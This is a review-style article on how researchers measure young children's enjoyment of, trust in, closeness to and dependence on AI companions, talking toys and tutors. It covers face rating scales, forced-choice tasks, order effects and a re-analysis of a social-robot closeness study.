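# Measuring how children feel about and relate to AI companions and tutors

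## What there is to measure, and why children are hard to ask

Researchers who study how children relate to artificial intelligence (AI) want to know whether children enjoy a product, believe its answers, feel close to it and can stop using it. They borrow methods from child psychology, from research on how people interact with robots and media, and from medicine, where doctors have long had to ask small children how much something hurts. They question children directly, set them small tasks, watch them play and ask the adults around them. This work is difficult because many of the children cannot read yet, many want to please the adult who is asking, and most questionnaires about people's relations with AI are written for adults.

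### The products and who uses them

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which respond to spoken questions and commands, are the kind of AI that reaches the youngest children. In Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*, a survey from May 2025, 37% of US parents with a child of 12 or younger reported that the child used a voice assistant. The share rose with age, from 27% for children aged 2 to 4 to 53% for those aged 11 to 12.

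An AI companion is a product that its makers want people to talk to as a friend or character. It may be a talking toy (such as Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio Interactive), a social robot (such as Miko 3) or a chatbot. In a poll by Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that studies young people and technology, nearly half of parents had bought an AI toy or device for their children or had considered buying one. Separate figures for robots are rare. Common Sense Media (2026) counts them as AI toys in its risk assessment, along with dolls and stuffed animals. BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026), a poll of 1,000 parents by the UK's standards body, found that half of children up to 16 had an AI toy or learning device. That question also covered tablets, so the result is only a loose upper limit on robot ownership.

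The best-known companion chatbot is probably Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. According to Axios' *AI companions*, the company has removed open-ended chat for under-18s. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) found that 72% of US teenagers had used a companion at least once. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) has the newest figures for younger children. It found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds, and 36% of 9-year-olds, had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

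An AI tutor, such as Khanmigo, teaches or helps with schoolwork through dialogue. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 US children in March 2026, found that 38% of 9- to 17-year-olds, and 31% of 9- to 12-year-olds, had used this kind of AI learning tool.

These figures depend heavily on who answers and what the question covers. In May 2025, parents told Pew that 15% of 11- and 12-year-olds used chatbots. Ten months later, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds told Common Sense Media that they had used one. Some of that gap is growth and some is probably use that parents do not see, but the two surveys cannot show how much each contributes.

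The type of product also doesn't determine what a child gets from it. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17, in which nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or when distressed. One child in the Common Sense Media survey wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend."

### Five things that studies run together

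A hypothetical six-year-old has a talking bear. She squeals when it starts a story, carries it round the house and tells everyone she loves it. When the bear says that whales are fish, she goes to ask her mother, but she is sure it would never trick her on purpose. At supper she leaves it on the stairs and does not mention it again until morning.

If a researcher asked how much she likes her bear, she would give the highest answer on any scale. Her answer would measure only her affect, which is what a child feels in the moment or about an activity, such as enjoyment, boredom or frustration. A worried adult might wrongly conclude from it that she believes whatever the bear tells her, or that she could not do without it.

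How children feel about AI is easy to confuse with how they use it. In the survey from the Youth AI Safety Institute, only 15% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who had used AI enjoyed it "a lot", and AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium in the survey. Yet 91% of AI users the same age told Common Sense Media that they used it for entertainment or just for fun. Both results can be true, since one question was about purpose and the other about feeling, but a study that took the 91% as a measure of enjoyment would be badly wrong.

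The girl's doubt about whales concerns epistemic trust, the readiness to accept what a source says as true. Her certainty that the bear would not trick her is relational trust, the belief that another is honest and means well. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) describes an earlier study of people who used AI for support with social anxiety, in which the two kinds of trust seem to be distinct. People with more severe difficulties came to trust the AI because they found it empathetic and non-judgemental, while for people with milder symptoms its inaccuracy limited their trust. A survey item such as "I trust it" would combine the two. Beliefs about AI in general are separate from both. In the Common Sense Media survey, 42% of children thought that AI can tell true things from false ones, but a child may well think so and still doubt a particular answer about whales.

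Closeness is a feeling of connectedness or friendship. Attachment is a stronger, lasting bond in which someone seeks another out for comfort and is distressed at separation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists four markers of attachment. The person stays close to the attachment figure, grieves its loss, turns to it when upset (a "safe haven") and gains confidence from it to explore (a "secure base"). De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, though the evidence comes mostly from adults and is most limited for the secure base.

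A finding that De Freitas cites shows why the wording of a question matters. Users of Replika, a companion app, did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing their companion than at losing a favourite car, brand or other app. But they did expect to mourn it more than any other technology, and only a pet ranked higher. A questionnaire that asked only about disappointment would have missed this difference. For the girl with the bear, seeing whom she runs to when she grazes her knee would be more informative than either question.

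Dependence is a pattern of use that the child cannot easily stop and that harms sleep, learning, mood or human relationships; "Telling dependence from fondness" sets out the criteria. The girl shows no sign of it. Surveys can use the word more broadly, however. Common Sense Media counted any of three answers as indicating dependency: that a month without AI would be hard (20% of AI users), that homework is difficult to start or complete without it (16% of those who use it for homework), and that AI sometimes understands the child better than most people do (11%). At least one of these answers was given by 29% of users, and by 25% of the 9- to 12-year-olds. But feeling understood is a kind of closeness, and a child could agree with that item and still put the device away easily. Only the homework item comes close to describing harm. Common Sense Media presents the count "for descriptive purposes",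 and it would be a mistake to quote the 29% as a rate of addiction.

### What changes between three and twelve

Health researchers have the most evidence on when children can report on themselves. In *Enhancing validity, reliability and participation in self-reported health outcome measurement for children*, Coombes, Bristowe and colleagues (2021) reviewed 81 studies and concluded that children under five cannot give dependable reports of their own health, that children up to seven think in either-or terms and need two answer options, and that those over eight can handle three. Children may need to be older than this to answer questions about AI, because a feeling about a robot is harder to judge than a sore arm.

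They are also less firm than they sound. *How young can children reliably and validly self-report* (Varni, Limbers and Burwinkle, 2007) analysed a health questionnaire from 8,591 children aged 5 to 16. The five- to seven-year-olds chose from three answers, each with a happy or sad face, and most of the scales gave consistent scores even at five. A Belgian study in the review by Coombes and colleagues suggests how both findings could be true. Children aged four to seven did better with three faces than with six, but the four- and five-year-olds could tell only two categories apart. A five-year-old may therefore answer a three-face scale quite consistently while treating it as a choice between two.

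How to question children depends on how well they read and how long they can pay attention. In the study by Varni and colleagues, adults read the questions to the five- to seven-year-olds or helped them with the form, while children aged eight and over filled it in alone. The questionnaire has 23 items and takes about five minutes, and even the five-year-olds left few items unanswered. Answers to a much longer questionnaire may reflect boredom with the questions. Having an adult read aloud solves the reading problem but creates another, because the child is then answering a person.

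Very young children tend to say yes to an interviewer. In *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, 40% of the toddlers who had obeyed an instruction not to peek at something still said they had peeked. Preschoolers respond to subtler cues. In *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, they guessed which of two cups hid a sticker, and an adult then asked a neutral follow-up question. The children tended to switch their guess if the adult knew where the sticker was, plausibly because a knowledgeable adult who withholds praise seems to be hinting that the guess was wrong. Children who are asked "Are you sure?" about a robot may change their answer for the same reason, although they know their own feelings better than the interviewer does.

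The order of the options also matters. *Cake or broccoli?* reports that young children who hear "X or Y?" tend to choose whichever option came last, so researchers should reverse the order for half of them. Some children say they don't know or don't answer. *Do Children Think it is Important to Predict Learning and Behaviour Problems*, a study of pupils' views on genetic screening, counted 90 "don't know" or missing answers in the youngest group, 84 in Year 2 (ages six and seven) and 31 in Year 5 (nine and ten). This may be because the children have limited language or because they sense the adult's power. Researchers who discard these answers lose mostly younger children.

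Negative wording affects even older children's answers. In another study from the review by Coombes and colleagues, 222 Dutch children aged 8 to 16 answered negatively worded questions as reliably as positive ones, but consistently differently. Disagreeing with "I don't miss the robot" therefore can't be treated as agreeing with "I miss the robot". Hypothetical questions are harder still. Common Sense Media asked children aged nine and over how hard a month without AI would be. A four-year-old has little idea how long a month is, let alone how they would feel near the end of it, and one real afternoon without the toy would probably reveal more.

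Pretend play makes even plain statements ambiguous. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes researchers filming 14 young children with Gabbo, an AI toy. Children hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Many parents and educators worried about "parasocial" relationships, though scholars dispute whether this term for one-sided ties to media figures applies here. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that the children might simply have vivid imaginations. A child who feeds a doll doesn't necessarily think it is hungry, and it can be hard to tell from film whether a child is pretending.

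Goodacre also described children of this age as "just starting to learn what friendship means". To many four-year-olds a friend is whoever is playing with them now, while by eleven or twelve the word usually implies loyalty and shared secrets. If half of each age group called a robot their friend, the younger children would mean something different from the older ones.

### Reliability, validity and the ceiling effect

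Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are across its items, occasions or raters. Researchers check consistency across occasions, called test-retest reliability, by repeating the measure and correlating the two sets of scores. A computerised faces scale in the review by Coombes and colleagues reached a correlation of .77 after fifteen minutes, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Children can remember their answers after fifteen minutes, but after several weeks a different score may reflect a real change of feeling.

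Agreement between raters means that two people judging the same child, for instance from the same video, give similar scores. Agreement is harder to reach between a parent and the child. Varni and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many studies, which found correlations above .50 between parents' and children's reports on physical activity but generally below .30 on emotional and social matters. At a correlation of .30, the two reports share only 9% of their variation, so a parent's answer cannot replace the child's.

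For consistency across items the usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. With *k* items, it is

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Suppose a closeness scale has five items, each with a variance of 1. If the answers are unrelated, the total score has a variance of 5 and alpha is 0. If every pair of items correlates at .50, the variance of the total rises to 15 and alpha to .83. Varni and colleagues apply the usual thresholds of .70 for comparing groups and .90 for judging an individual child. Alpha is less trustworthy with small children because some of them say yes to everything, and if yes always means closer, this makes the items correlate and raises alpha.

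Validity is how far a measure captures what its makers say it captures. Varni and colleagues tested it by comparing healthy and chronically ill children, who should differ in quality of life. The healthy children reported better quality of life at every age from five. Researchers could test a closeness scale similarly, by checking whether children rate a best friend as closer than a stranger. Consistency alone does not make a measure valid. In a study of 75 children aged 5 to 12, also in the review by Coombes and colleagues, different faces scales for pain correlated at .81 or higher. Yet children rated the same pain as worse on scales that began with a smiling face than on those that began with a neutral one, probably because the smiling face led them to rate their mood as well as their pain.

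A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the top of a scale that the scale cannot show differences or increases. This is a common problem with the Smileyometer, a five-face rating scale. If nine in ten children give a robot the happiest face when they first meet it, researchers cannot tell a better robot from a worse one or see whether the children have grown fonder of the robot a month later.

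The table pairs each thing researchers can measure with the methods that suit each age. A pictographic scale is a rating scale whose answers are pictures, such as faces, bars or overlapping circles. A withdrawal test is a planned period without the AI, in which researchers record what the child feels, does and can do.

| What to measure | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–7 | Ages 8–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect | Watching face, voice and return to the product | Watching; two or three faces, read aloud | Ratings with three or four options; rankings |
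| Epistemic trust | Tasks in which the AI and a person give different answers | The same tasks | The same tasks; whether the child checks answers |
| Relational trust | Little beyond watching what the child confides | Short either-or questions in varied order | Interviews; short questionnaires |
| Closeness | Watching; parents' reports | Simple pictographic scales, read aloud | Pictographic scales; questionnaires |
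| Attachment | Watching whom the child seeks when upset | Watching; parents' diaries | Watching; diaries; the child's own account |
| Dependence | Parents' records of sleep and play; short withdrawal test | The same, with teachers' reports | Withdrawal test; usage logs; reports from child and adults |

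## Asking children how they feel with faces, choices and rankings

A row of cartoon faces is a common way to ask children whether they enjoyed a toy or game. The best-known row, the Smileyometer, is part of the Fun Toolkit, three short tools that Janet Read and her colleagues introduced in 2002 for testing technology with children. *Using the Smileyometer to measure UX with children* (Read and Horton, 2025) reviews two decades of its use in measuring user experience (UX) and adds two case studies. It reports that more than 500 academic papers have cited the Smileyometer. Its examples are mostly games and educational products, with a few robots, so the results apply to AI companions and tutors partly by analogy.

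These tools measure only affect. The section "Measuring closeness and attachment by asking the child" covers picture scales for closeness, some of which use bars instead of faces.

### The three tools in the Fun Toolkit

The Smileyometer has five faces, labelled Awful, Not very good, Good, Really good and Brilliant. Children who helped to draw the faces took a straight mouth to mean boredom or irritation, so the designers gave the middle face a slight smile. As a result, the scale has three pleasant answers and two unpleasant ones.

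An adult shows the child the product and asks how much fun it will be. The child marks a face, uses the product and then marks a face on a new row for how much fun it was. Comparing the two answers shows whether the product met the child's expectations. A child who marks Brilliant beforehand and Good afterwards is probably disappointed, although the second answer alone would look like mild approval.

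In the Again-Again table, the child answers "Would you like to do this again?" for each activity by ticking Yes, Maybe or No. The question is about what the child wants to do next, so a child who is too polite to call a toy boring may still admit to not wanting another go.

In the Fun Sorter, children rank several products, for instance from most to least fun and then from easiest to hardest to learn. Younger children can sort pictures. Separate rankings are useful for AI tutors, since a child might find one tutor the easiest to use and also the dullest.

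Read and her colleagues intended researchers to combine these tools, but few do. Of the 87 papers in the review that used the Smileyometer, 18 used it with another part of the toolkit and a further 8 used it before and after an activity. Most of the rest collected a single rating at the end. Several studies found that Smileyometer ratings agreed with results from the Again-Again table or the Fun Sorter. This agreement is encouraging, but the same child gives all the answers on the same afternoon, and a wish to please the adult could raise all of them.

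### How children use the faces

Younger children give higher ratings and vary them less. In a 2006 study that Read and Horton describe, 47 children aged 7 to 9 and 26 aged 12 to 13 rated a set of online games. Over 40% of the younger group gave every game the same score, compared with under 10% of the older group. In the original 2002 studies, about 60% of children aged 6 to 10 chose the top face both before and after an activity.

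A child who gives every game the same score may like them all equally. Young children do seem to vary their ratings when the products differ enough. In a 2012 study, adults predicted how much children would enjoy three products. The six- and seven-year-olds gave an average rating of 4.8 to the product the adults expected them to enjoy most, and 3.5 and 3.6 to the other two. There were only 24 children in this age group, but they clearly were not just ticking the happiest face.

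The largest set of ratings gives more cause for concern. Lehnert (2024), in *Measuring Children's User Experience with E-Assessments*, analysed answers from 3,261 French pupils aged six to eight who took a school test on a tablet. Before and after the test, a recorded voice asked them how they were feeling and how good they were at using a tablet. They answered the first question with the five faces and the second with five thumbs. Most answers were near the top of both scales. The correlation between children's face ratings before and after the test was only .27 in the older year group and .21 in the younger. The test may have changed the children's moods, so these figures alone don't prove that the ratings were careless.

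But before the test, children's mood ratings on the faces correlated with their ratings of their own tablet skills on the thumbs at .60 in the older group and .53 in the younger, though the two questions had little to do with each other. These mood ratings were more closely correlated with the tablet-skill ratings than with the children's mood ratings an hour or so later. Some children were probably choosing the same place in the row whatever the question.

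Lehnert also interviewed 25 children, most of them aged six to eight, about why they had picked a face. One didn't like school, one had a headache, one was looking forward to a picnic at the zoo, and several were pleased to meet the researchers. "How are you feeling right now?" is therefore a poor question about a product. "How much fun was it to talk to the robot?" is better because it at least directs the child's attention to the robot. Children do like the faces. Seventeen of the 25 preferred them to the two other picture scales they saw, and in the main study fewer than 2% of face questions went unanswered.

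### When both toys score 4.6

Suppose that 20 six-year-olds each play with a talking fox and a talking robot, and that half of them start with the fox. Each toy gets 14 ratings of Brilliant, 4 of Really good and 2 of Good. The average for each is

(14 × 5 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 20 = 4.6

The researcher then puts both toys on the table, asks which was more fun and goes through the Again-Again question for each.

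| | Talking fox | Talking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the faces | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Children who chose it as more fun | 16 | 4 |
| Want to play again: Yes / Maybe / No | 17 / 2 / 1 | 8 / 7 / 5 |

Twelve of the children had given both toys the top rating, Brilliant, so their ratings could not show which they preferred. All twelve chose the fox. Of the other eight, four had rated the fox higher and four the robot, and each chose the toy they had rated higher. This made the total 16 to 4 for the fox. If the children had no real preference and each chose at random, a split at least that wide, in either direction, would occur only about 1.2% of the time.

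The Again-Again answers show whether children want to play with each toy again. The choice cannot show this, because sixteen children could prefer the fox even if they all disliked both toys. Here, most want to play with the fox again, but fewer than half are sure they want to play with the robot again, despite its score of 4.6.

*Five Degrees of Happiness*, by Hall, Hume and Tazzyman, compared two versions of an educational game, one in which children built messages from pictures and one in which they chose text from a menu. In a pilot with 12 children, whichever version came first tended to get very high ratings, which left no room to rate the second one higher. The researchers then tested 71 children aged 9 to 11, using livelier, more colourful faces on the rating scale. Eight rating questions showed relatively little difference between the versions. But when the children put a gold star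 on a picture of their favourite, 55 stars went to the picture version and 5 to the menu.

Hall and her colleagues changed the faces to try to get children to use the whole scale. They first replaced the saddest face with a slightly unhappy one, but none of 23 children chose a negative face, even for homework. When they made the lowest face neutral, four of 26 children used it, and only for homework. Finally, they made all five faces happy, and children used all five.

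A wider spread of answers isn't necessarily more accurate, and each version of the scale went to different children who had played different parts of the game. Answers also still clustered at the top of the scale. In the final evaluation, with 132 children, the median answer to whether they liked the game was the top score. Read and Horton object that removing the negative faces doesn't fix the original problem, since a child who starts at the top score still can't go any higher. It also leaves a child who had a bad time with no honest answer to choose. Some children chose Awful in a robot study by Tsoi and colleagues (2021), and anyone testing a talking toy needs to know about such answers.

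### This-or-That and other simpler questions

Comparing two objects is easier for a small child than finding a place for one object among five faces. Bieke Zaman, a Belgian researcher, found the Fun Toolkit poorly suited to children of six and under while she was evaluating a game for 3- to 13-year-olds. Zaman (2011), in *Making choices and mixing methods*, describes the alternative that she developed, This-or-That:

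1. The child plays with each product while the researcher watches.
2. An adult asks direct questions, such as which one was more fun, and the child answers by pointing.
3. The adult asks the child to explain the choice, starting from something the child liked about the product and working towards why it mattered.

The child doesn't need to read and hardly needs to speak until the last step. Pointing has its own biases, so the adult should vary the order of the names, as with any "X or Y?" question, and also swap the toys' positions. A reversed question, such as "Which one was more boring?", helps identify a child who always points to the same toy.

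The direct evidence for This-or-That is disputed. In 2013 Zaman and colleagues reported that it worked better than the Smileyometer with preschoolers. Read and Horton reply that the study had no ratings from before play and that the two games were very similar, so they could well have deserved similar ratings and the Smileyometer may not have been wrong. But Hall and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the ratings did not match the children's preferences. If children consistently preferred one game, even slightly, the Smileyometer missed a real difference. That would matter to a researcher choosing between two designs, but not to one who only wants to know whether children enjoy both.

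Forced choices make preferences look stronger. *Comparing methods of social preference assessment in childhood* (2024) measured how much 100 children aged five and six preferred children of their own gender, race or accent. Their choices and their ratings on a six-point scale were correlated, but the choices gave larger estimates of preference in every domain. This makes sense, because a forced choice counts a slight preference for the fox the same as a strong one. The 16 votes in the invented example show that most of the children preferred the fox, but not how strongly.

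Choices are not always more sensitive than ratings. In *Measuring food liking in children*, Leon, Couronne and colleagues (1999) had 169 children aged 4 to 10 judge five biscuits spread with different jams. The children compared the biscuits in pairs, ranked them and sorted them into categories of liking, doing each task twice. Sorting into categories separated the biscuits slightly better than the other methods. Food may be easier to rate than half an hour with a robot, but the result is a good reason not to drop ratings. Comparing pairs also becomes tiring as products are added, because *n* products make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three toys need 3 questions, and five toys need 10.

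Best-worst scaling also uses choices, asking people to pick the best and worst items from a small set. *Beyond Likert ratings* explains why this might suit children. To use a rating scale consistently, they have to mean the same thing by "four" from start to finish, and young children may not have the memory or strategies to do so. With best-worst scaling, everything they need to compare is in front of them.

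Other researchers have kept to self-report but changed the form. *Giggle gauge* (Dietz, Pease and colleagues, 2020) presents an instrument for measuring children's engagement with technology. Read and Horton explain that it was developed because the Smileyometer attracts extreme answers and because comparing five pictures takes younger children effort. Lehnert recommends the Self-Assessment Manikin, a questionnaire that uses pictures for both questions and answers, as a model for future scales, but did not test it. For a preschooler comparing two toys, This-or-That is the better place to start.

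### Are faces useless under six?

Some researchers avoid the Smileyometer because its inventors once warned that it did not suit children under six. Read and Horton's first case study responds to this warning. Children aged three and four at two UK pre-schools tried iPad games, worksheets and talks with slides, on topics such as counting and hand-washing. An adult read the labels aloud, and the children marked a face before and after each activity.

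Based on attendance over four weeks, the researchers could have collected 168 before-and-after pairs. They collected 127, of which 117 were readable. On the other ten sheets, children had skipped a row, chosen more than one face or, in one case, marked everything. Adults filled in many of the sheets while the children pointed, so the 117 pairs show that the children could choose a face, but not that they could complete the form alone.

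The children didn't choose Brilliant every time. If they had picked faces at random, 4% of pairs would have been Brilliant both times. The actual share was 14% in the first week, then 29%, 36% and 40% in the next three. The overall share was about 30%, half the figure from the older children in 2002. Read and Horton conclude that children this young can use the scale, with help, and that they do discriminate in their answers.

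The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is weaker because a child who points at random also produces a good spread of answers. To show that children were discriminating, their choices of face would have to match something else, such as which activity they went back to. The published results pool the iPad games with the worksheets and talks, so they don't show whether the children rated one above another. The researchers' notes are mixed. One researcher thought the children were starting to connect the faces with their experience. Another suspected that they had only understood the instruction to point to a face, and a child who seemed to be "really enjoying the activity" chose Not very good. The rise in top scores could reflect growing enjoyment, familiarity with the researchers or habit.

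Other studies in the review don't establish whether young children's ratings reflect how they feel. Sargeant and Mueller (2018) found that 22 of 26 children aged three to five chose one of the top two faces. Joly (2007) is more relevant because four-year-olds who had trouble with the activity gave it low scores, but only five children took part.

A preschooler's Smileyometer score has some use, but nobody should rely on it alone. Health researchers have also found that children under five can barely manage two categories, which is another reason to avoid a row of five faces. With three- and four-year-olds, it is safer to have the child point to one of two toys and to watch the child play. At five, two or three faces will probably give as much information as five. If researchers use the full row, they should first check that each child understands it, and treat the scores as a supplement to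 other measures.

### What the order of the products does

Even children who understand the scale well may rate a product differently depending on when they meet it. In Read and Horton's second case study, 135 children aged 8 to 11 played physical games in small groups. The games were Shark (a plastic shark that bites at random), the card games Dobble and Top Trumps, and an ocean-themed bingo. Each child rated three of them before and after playing, and only four children chose Brilliant every time.

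The table gives the average rating after play, according to whether a game was the first or third that the children met.

| Game | Met first | Met third |
|---|---|---|
| Shark | 4.29 | 4.40 |
| Dobble | 3.71 | 3.21 |
| Top Trumps | 3.95 | 3.33 |
| Bingo | 3.58 | 3.73 |

Two games lost half a point or more and the other two gained slightly, so the children weren't simply getting tired of rating. Different groups of 24 to 39 children played each game in each position, so some of the differences may be chance, but they are large enough to mislead. Over all positions, Dobble and Top Trumps were almost level, at 3.55 and 3.54. The averages for each position suggest that Top Trumps would have won by about 0.7 if every child had played it first and Dobble third, and that Dobble would have won by about 0.4 in the opposite order.

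Read and Horton expected that playing the most enjoyable game first would make later games seem worse, but they found no good evidence for this. Sixteen children who played Shark and then Dobble gave Dobble an average of 3.5, while another sixteen who played Dobble first gave it 3.75. That difference is equivalent to four of the sixteen children each choosing a face one point higher.

Before playing, children who met Shark third also had higher expectations of it (4.06) than those who met it first (3.71), perhaps because they had seen other groups enjoying it. Younger children may be more impressionable. In a 1980 study by Birch, described in IFT's *Conducting sensory research with children*, three- to five-year-olds started to choose vegetables they had disliked after seeing other children eat them. Their liking ratings were still different weeks later, with no other children present. A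 child who rates a robot while classmates cheer for it may therefore be reporting the classmates' opinion, and may continue to hold that opinion afterwards.

### Running a session

A session should begin with practice questions whose answers the researcher can predict, as Read and Horton recommend. In a robot study by Leite and colleagues (2017), children aged 4 to 10 used the faces to answer how much they liked ice cream, how much they liked broccoli and how they felt when they stubbed a toe. The broccoli question is the least useful of the three because some children love broccoli. A child who chooses Brilliant for a stubbed toe either misunderstood the faces or is joking. The adult can explain again and, if that doesn't help, switch to This-or-That. The researchers should decide before the study how they will treat such children's ratings, so that they cannot drop inconvenient ones later.

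The child then rates the product before using it. Children who had seen Leite's robot but not yet talked to it rated it so highly that their ratings had little room to rise. With only a final rating, researchers would have attributed this initial enthusiasm to the conversation. Children are also often in a good mood before these sessions. When Hall and her colleagues asked their 71 participants about their mood beforehand, the average was 1.67 on a scale where 1 was the best. They suggest that children expect any such visit to be more fun than a normal lesson.

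The first answer should be out of sight when the child gives the next one. Read and Horton's team hid it by folding the sheet between the two rows, which takes almost no effort. Two of the researchers forgot to fold it, and the answers they collected looked no different, but the team judged this only by eye.

Children's answers can also depend on who asks. St. Pierre, White and Johnson (2022) list the precautions experimental psychologists usually take: a rehearsed script, a neutral face and a fairly flat voice. These don't control for who the adult is. In a 2020 study by Lehnert and colleagues, children seemed to give fewer extremely positive ratings when the voice was a woman's. Researchers should therefore use the same voice to ask about every product, which is easy with a recording. The child should not think that the person asking made or owns the toy. The toy should not ask either,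 because it is hard to say no to "Did you like playing with me?" without seeming rude.

Each child also needs something to compare the product with. Sim, Cassidy and Read gave 37 children aged seven to nine a matching game on an iPad, on paper or as a rough sketch, and tools from the Fun Toolkit showed little difference in their experience. The sketch may have been as much fun as the other versions, but each child saw only one version, so none could compare them. In a study of a talking toy, a good comparison would be the same toy with its speech switched off, to show how much of the enjoyment comes from the conversation. Every child should try both versions, with half starting on each, then answer the Again-Again question and choose between the two.

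Finally, researchers should report how many children chose each face. Read and Horton accept averages as an illustration when comparing products, but prefer percentages for a single set of ratings. The step from Awful to Not very good may not be the same size as the step from Really good to Brilliant, but averaging counts them as equal. An average can also hide a minority's ratings. A talking toy averages 4 if every child rates it Really good, but also if three-quarters choose Brilliant and a quarter choose Awful. In the second case, the researchers should go back to the video ("Watching what children do") to find out what upset the children who chose Awful.

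## Measuring closeness and attachment by asking the child

A child can enjoy playing with a robot without feeling close to it. Researchers measuring closeness therefore ask about the relationship itself, and often ask the same question about a friend, a parent or a pet for comparison. Most of the tested questions come from studies of social robots, so anyone studying talking toys, companion chatbots or AI tutors has to borrow them.

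### Four tasks for children who cannot yet read

In *Measuring Young Children's Long-Term Relationships with Social Robots*, Kory Westlund, Park and colleagues (2018) tried out four tasks meant for five- and six-year-olds. The 44 children, aged 4 to 7, came from three Boston-area schools. Each had seven sessions over two months with Tega, a robot that told stories and asked the child to retell them.

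The **overlapping circles** task adapts an adult scale called Inclusion of Other in Self. An adult shows the child seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last. The child points to the pair that best shows their relationship with someone, which gives a score from 1 to 7. The child answers for a best friend, a parent, a pet or favourite toy, a film villain they dislike, and the robot.

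In the **Social-Relational Interview**, an adult asks seven questions about how the child thinks the robot feels. Five are about whether the robot would be sad if a child was mean to it, be sad without friends, help a child, share a secret and cheer up a sad child. The other two are about whether it really wants to be friends and really likes the child, or is only pretending. A friend-like answer scores 2, "maybe" or "don't know" scores 1 and a negative answer scores 0. The adult then asks why, and whether the child would feel the same way.

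**Describing a friend and the robot to a puppet.** A puppet asks the child to help it learn about people and robots, and the child describes their best friend and the robot Tega. A puppet does the asking because a child may wonder why an adult who runs robot sessions needs to ask what a robot is like.

**Self-disclosure.** The robot tells the child about a weakness, such as being bad at singing, and waits. It then asks what the child is not so good at. Researchers measure how much the child tells it and sort the answers by subject.

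The children did the first three tasks after their first and last sessions, and the self-disclosure task during their second session and again during their last. Nobody questioned them before they met Tega, so the early scores reflect the excitement of a first meeting.

### What the circles showed

The table gives the average circle scores.

| | After first session | After last session | Change |
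|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 4.84 | 5.24 | +0.40 |
| Best friend | 4.82 | 5.03 | +0.21 |
| Pet or favourite toy | 4.68 | 5.00 | +0.32 |
| Robot | 4.55 | 5.10 | +0.55 |
| Film villain | 1.81 | 1.77 | −0.04 |

The villain is the most useful comparison because his low score shows that most of the children knew which end of the row meant "close". If they had simply liked pointing at the big overlap, he would have scored as high as everyone else.

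By the end, the robot scored slightly higher than the best friend and almost as high as the parent. It is hard to believe that seven storytelling sessions made children feel almost as close to a robot as to a parent. Many of them were probably using the circles to separate those they liked from those they didn't. A harder test would add somebody neutral, such as a classmate the child rarely plays with. If the classmate also scored 5, the circles would be measuring little more than liking.

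Kory Westlund and colleagues also tested whether each score differed from chance, using the formula

t = (average − chance value) / (standard deviation / √*n*)

They took 3.5 as the chance value. But a child who points at random at seven pictures will average 4, because (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7) / 7 = 4. After the first session, 44 children gave the robot an average of 4.55, with a standard deviation of 1.73. Against the correct value,

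t = (4.55 − 4) / (1.73 / √44) = 0.55 / 0.261 = 2.1

This is roughly half the published figure of 4.01, and the p-value is about .04. So after one session the robot's score was only modestly higher than random pointing would produce. After the last session, 41 children gave the robot an average of 5.10 (SD = 1.79), which makes t 3.9. The paper reports 14.7, which matches a comparison with 1, the lowest possible score. Its other figures for the last session seem to contain the same mistake. For example, the villain's t-value is positive, but it would be negative if his average of 1.77 were compared with 3.5. The corrected figures still support the paper's claim that the children placed the robot on the close side of the scale.

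The evidence that the children grew closer to the robot is weaker. Its score rose by 0.55, but the p-value was .092, above the usual threshold of .05. The scores for the parent, friend and pet also rose, by 0.31 on average, so about a quarter of a point was specific to the robot. Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest that the children may have understood the circles better the second time. Among the four boys at one school, the average score rose over two months from 2.00 to 4.00 for best friends, from 2.75 to 5.50 for parents, and from 3.25 to 5.25 for the robot. The boys probably had not grown that much closer to everyone, but a researcher who had asked only about the robot would have reported a growing friendship.

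Individual children's scores were also unstable. The correlation between the first and last scores was between .22 and .39, depending on whom the question was about. Even at .39, the first score accounts for only 15% of the variation in the last. Kory Westlund and colleagues point out that children change their minds about others and may have had a different best friend or villain in mind the second time. That explanation is fair for friends but less convincing for parents. The circles may be good enough for comparing groups, but they can't track one child. This matters because the researchers hope a robot could eventually use such measures to notice that a child is too attached and suggest talking to a person.

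The reported alphas of .74 and .68 for the circles do not show that the robot's score is reliable. The five "items" are five different relationships, so alpha mainly shows whether children who feel close to one person also feel close to the others, or just like to point at the ends of the row.

### What the other three tasks added

The interview's total score hardly changed (10.8 to 10.6 out of 14), but on one question, children's belief that the robot really liked them fell from 1.76 to 1.37 out of 2 (p = .013), while the robot's circle score rose. Some children may have felt as close to Tega as ever while becoming less sure that it felt anything for them. With seven questions, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the fall needs to be replicated. Because the interview is about the robot's feelings, it is a better measure of relational trust than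 of closeness.

Asking children why they gave an answer was essential to interpreting it. Answers about sharing secrets averaged 1.00, exactly what guessing would produce, but the children's explanations showed that this was not necessarily a sign of distance from the robot. Some had learned that keeping secrets is wrong, and one said her teacher did not want children telling secrets in class. Two children said the robot would not help anyone because it had no legs. When the adult asked further, they decided that it would help if it did not have to move.

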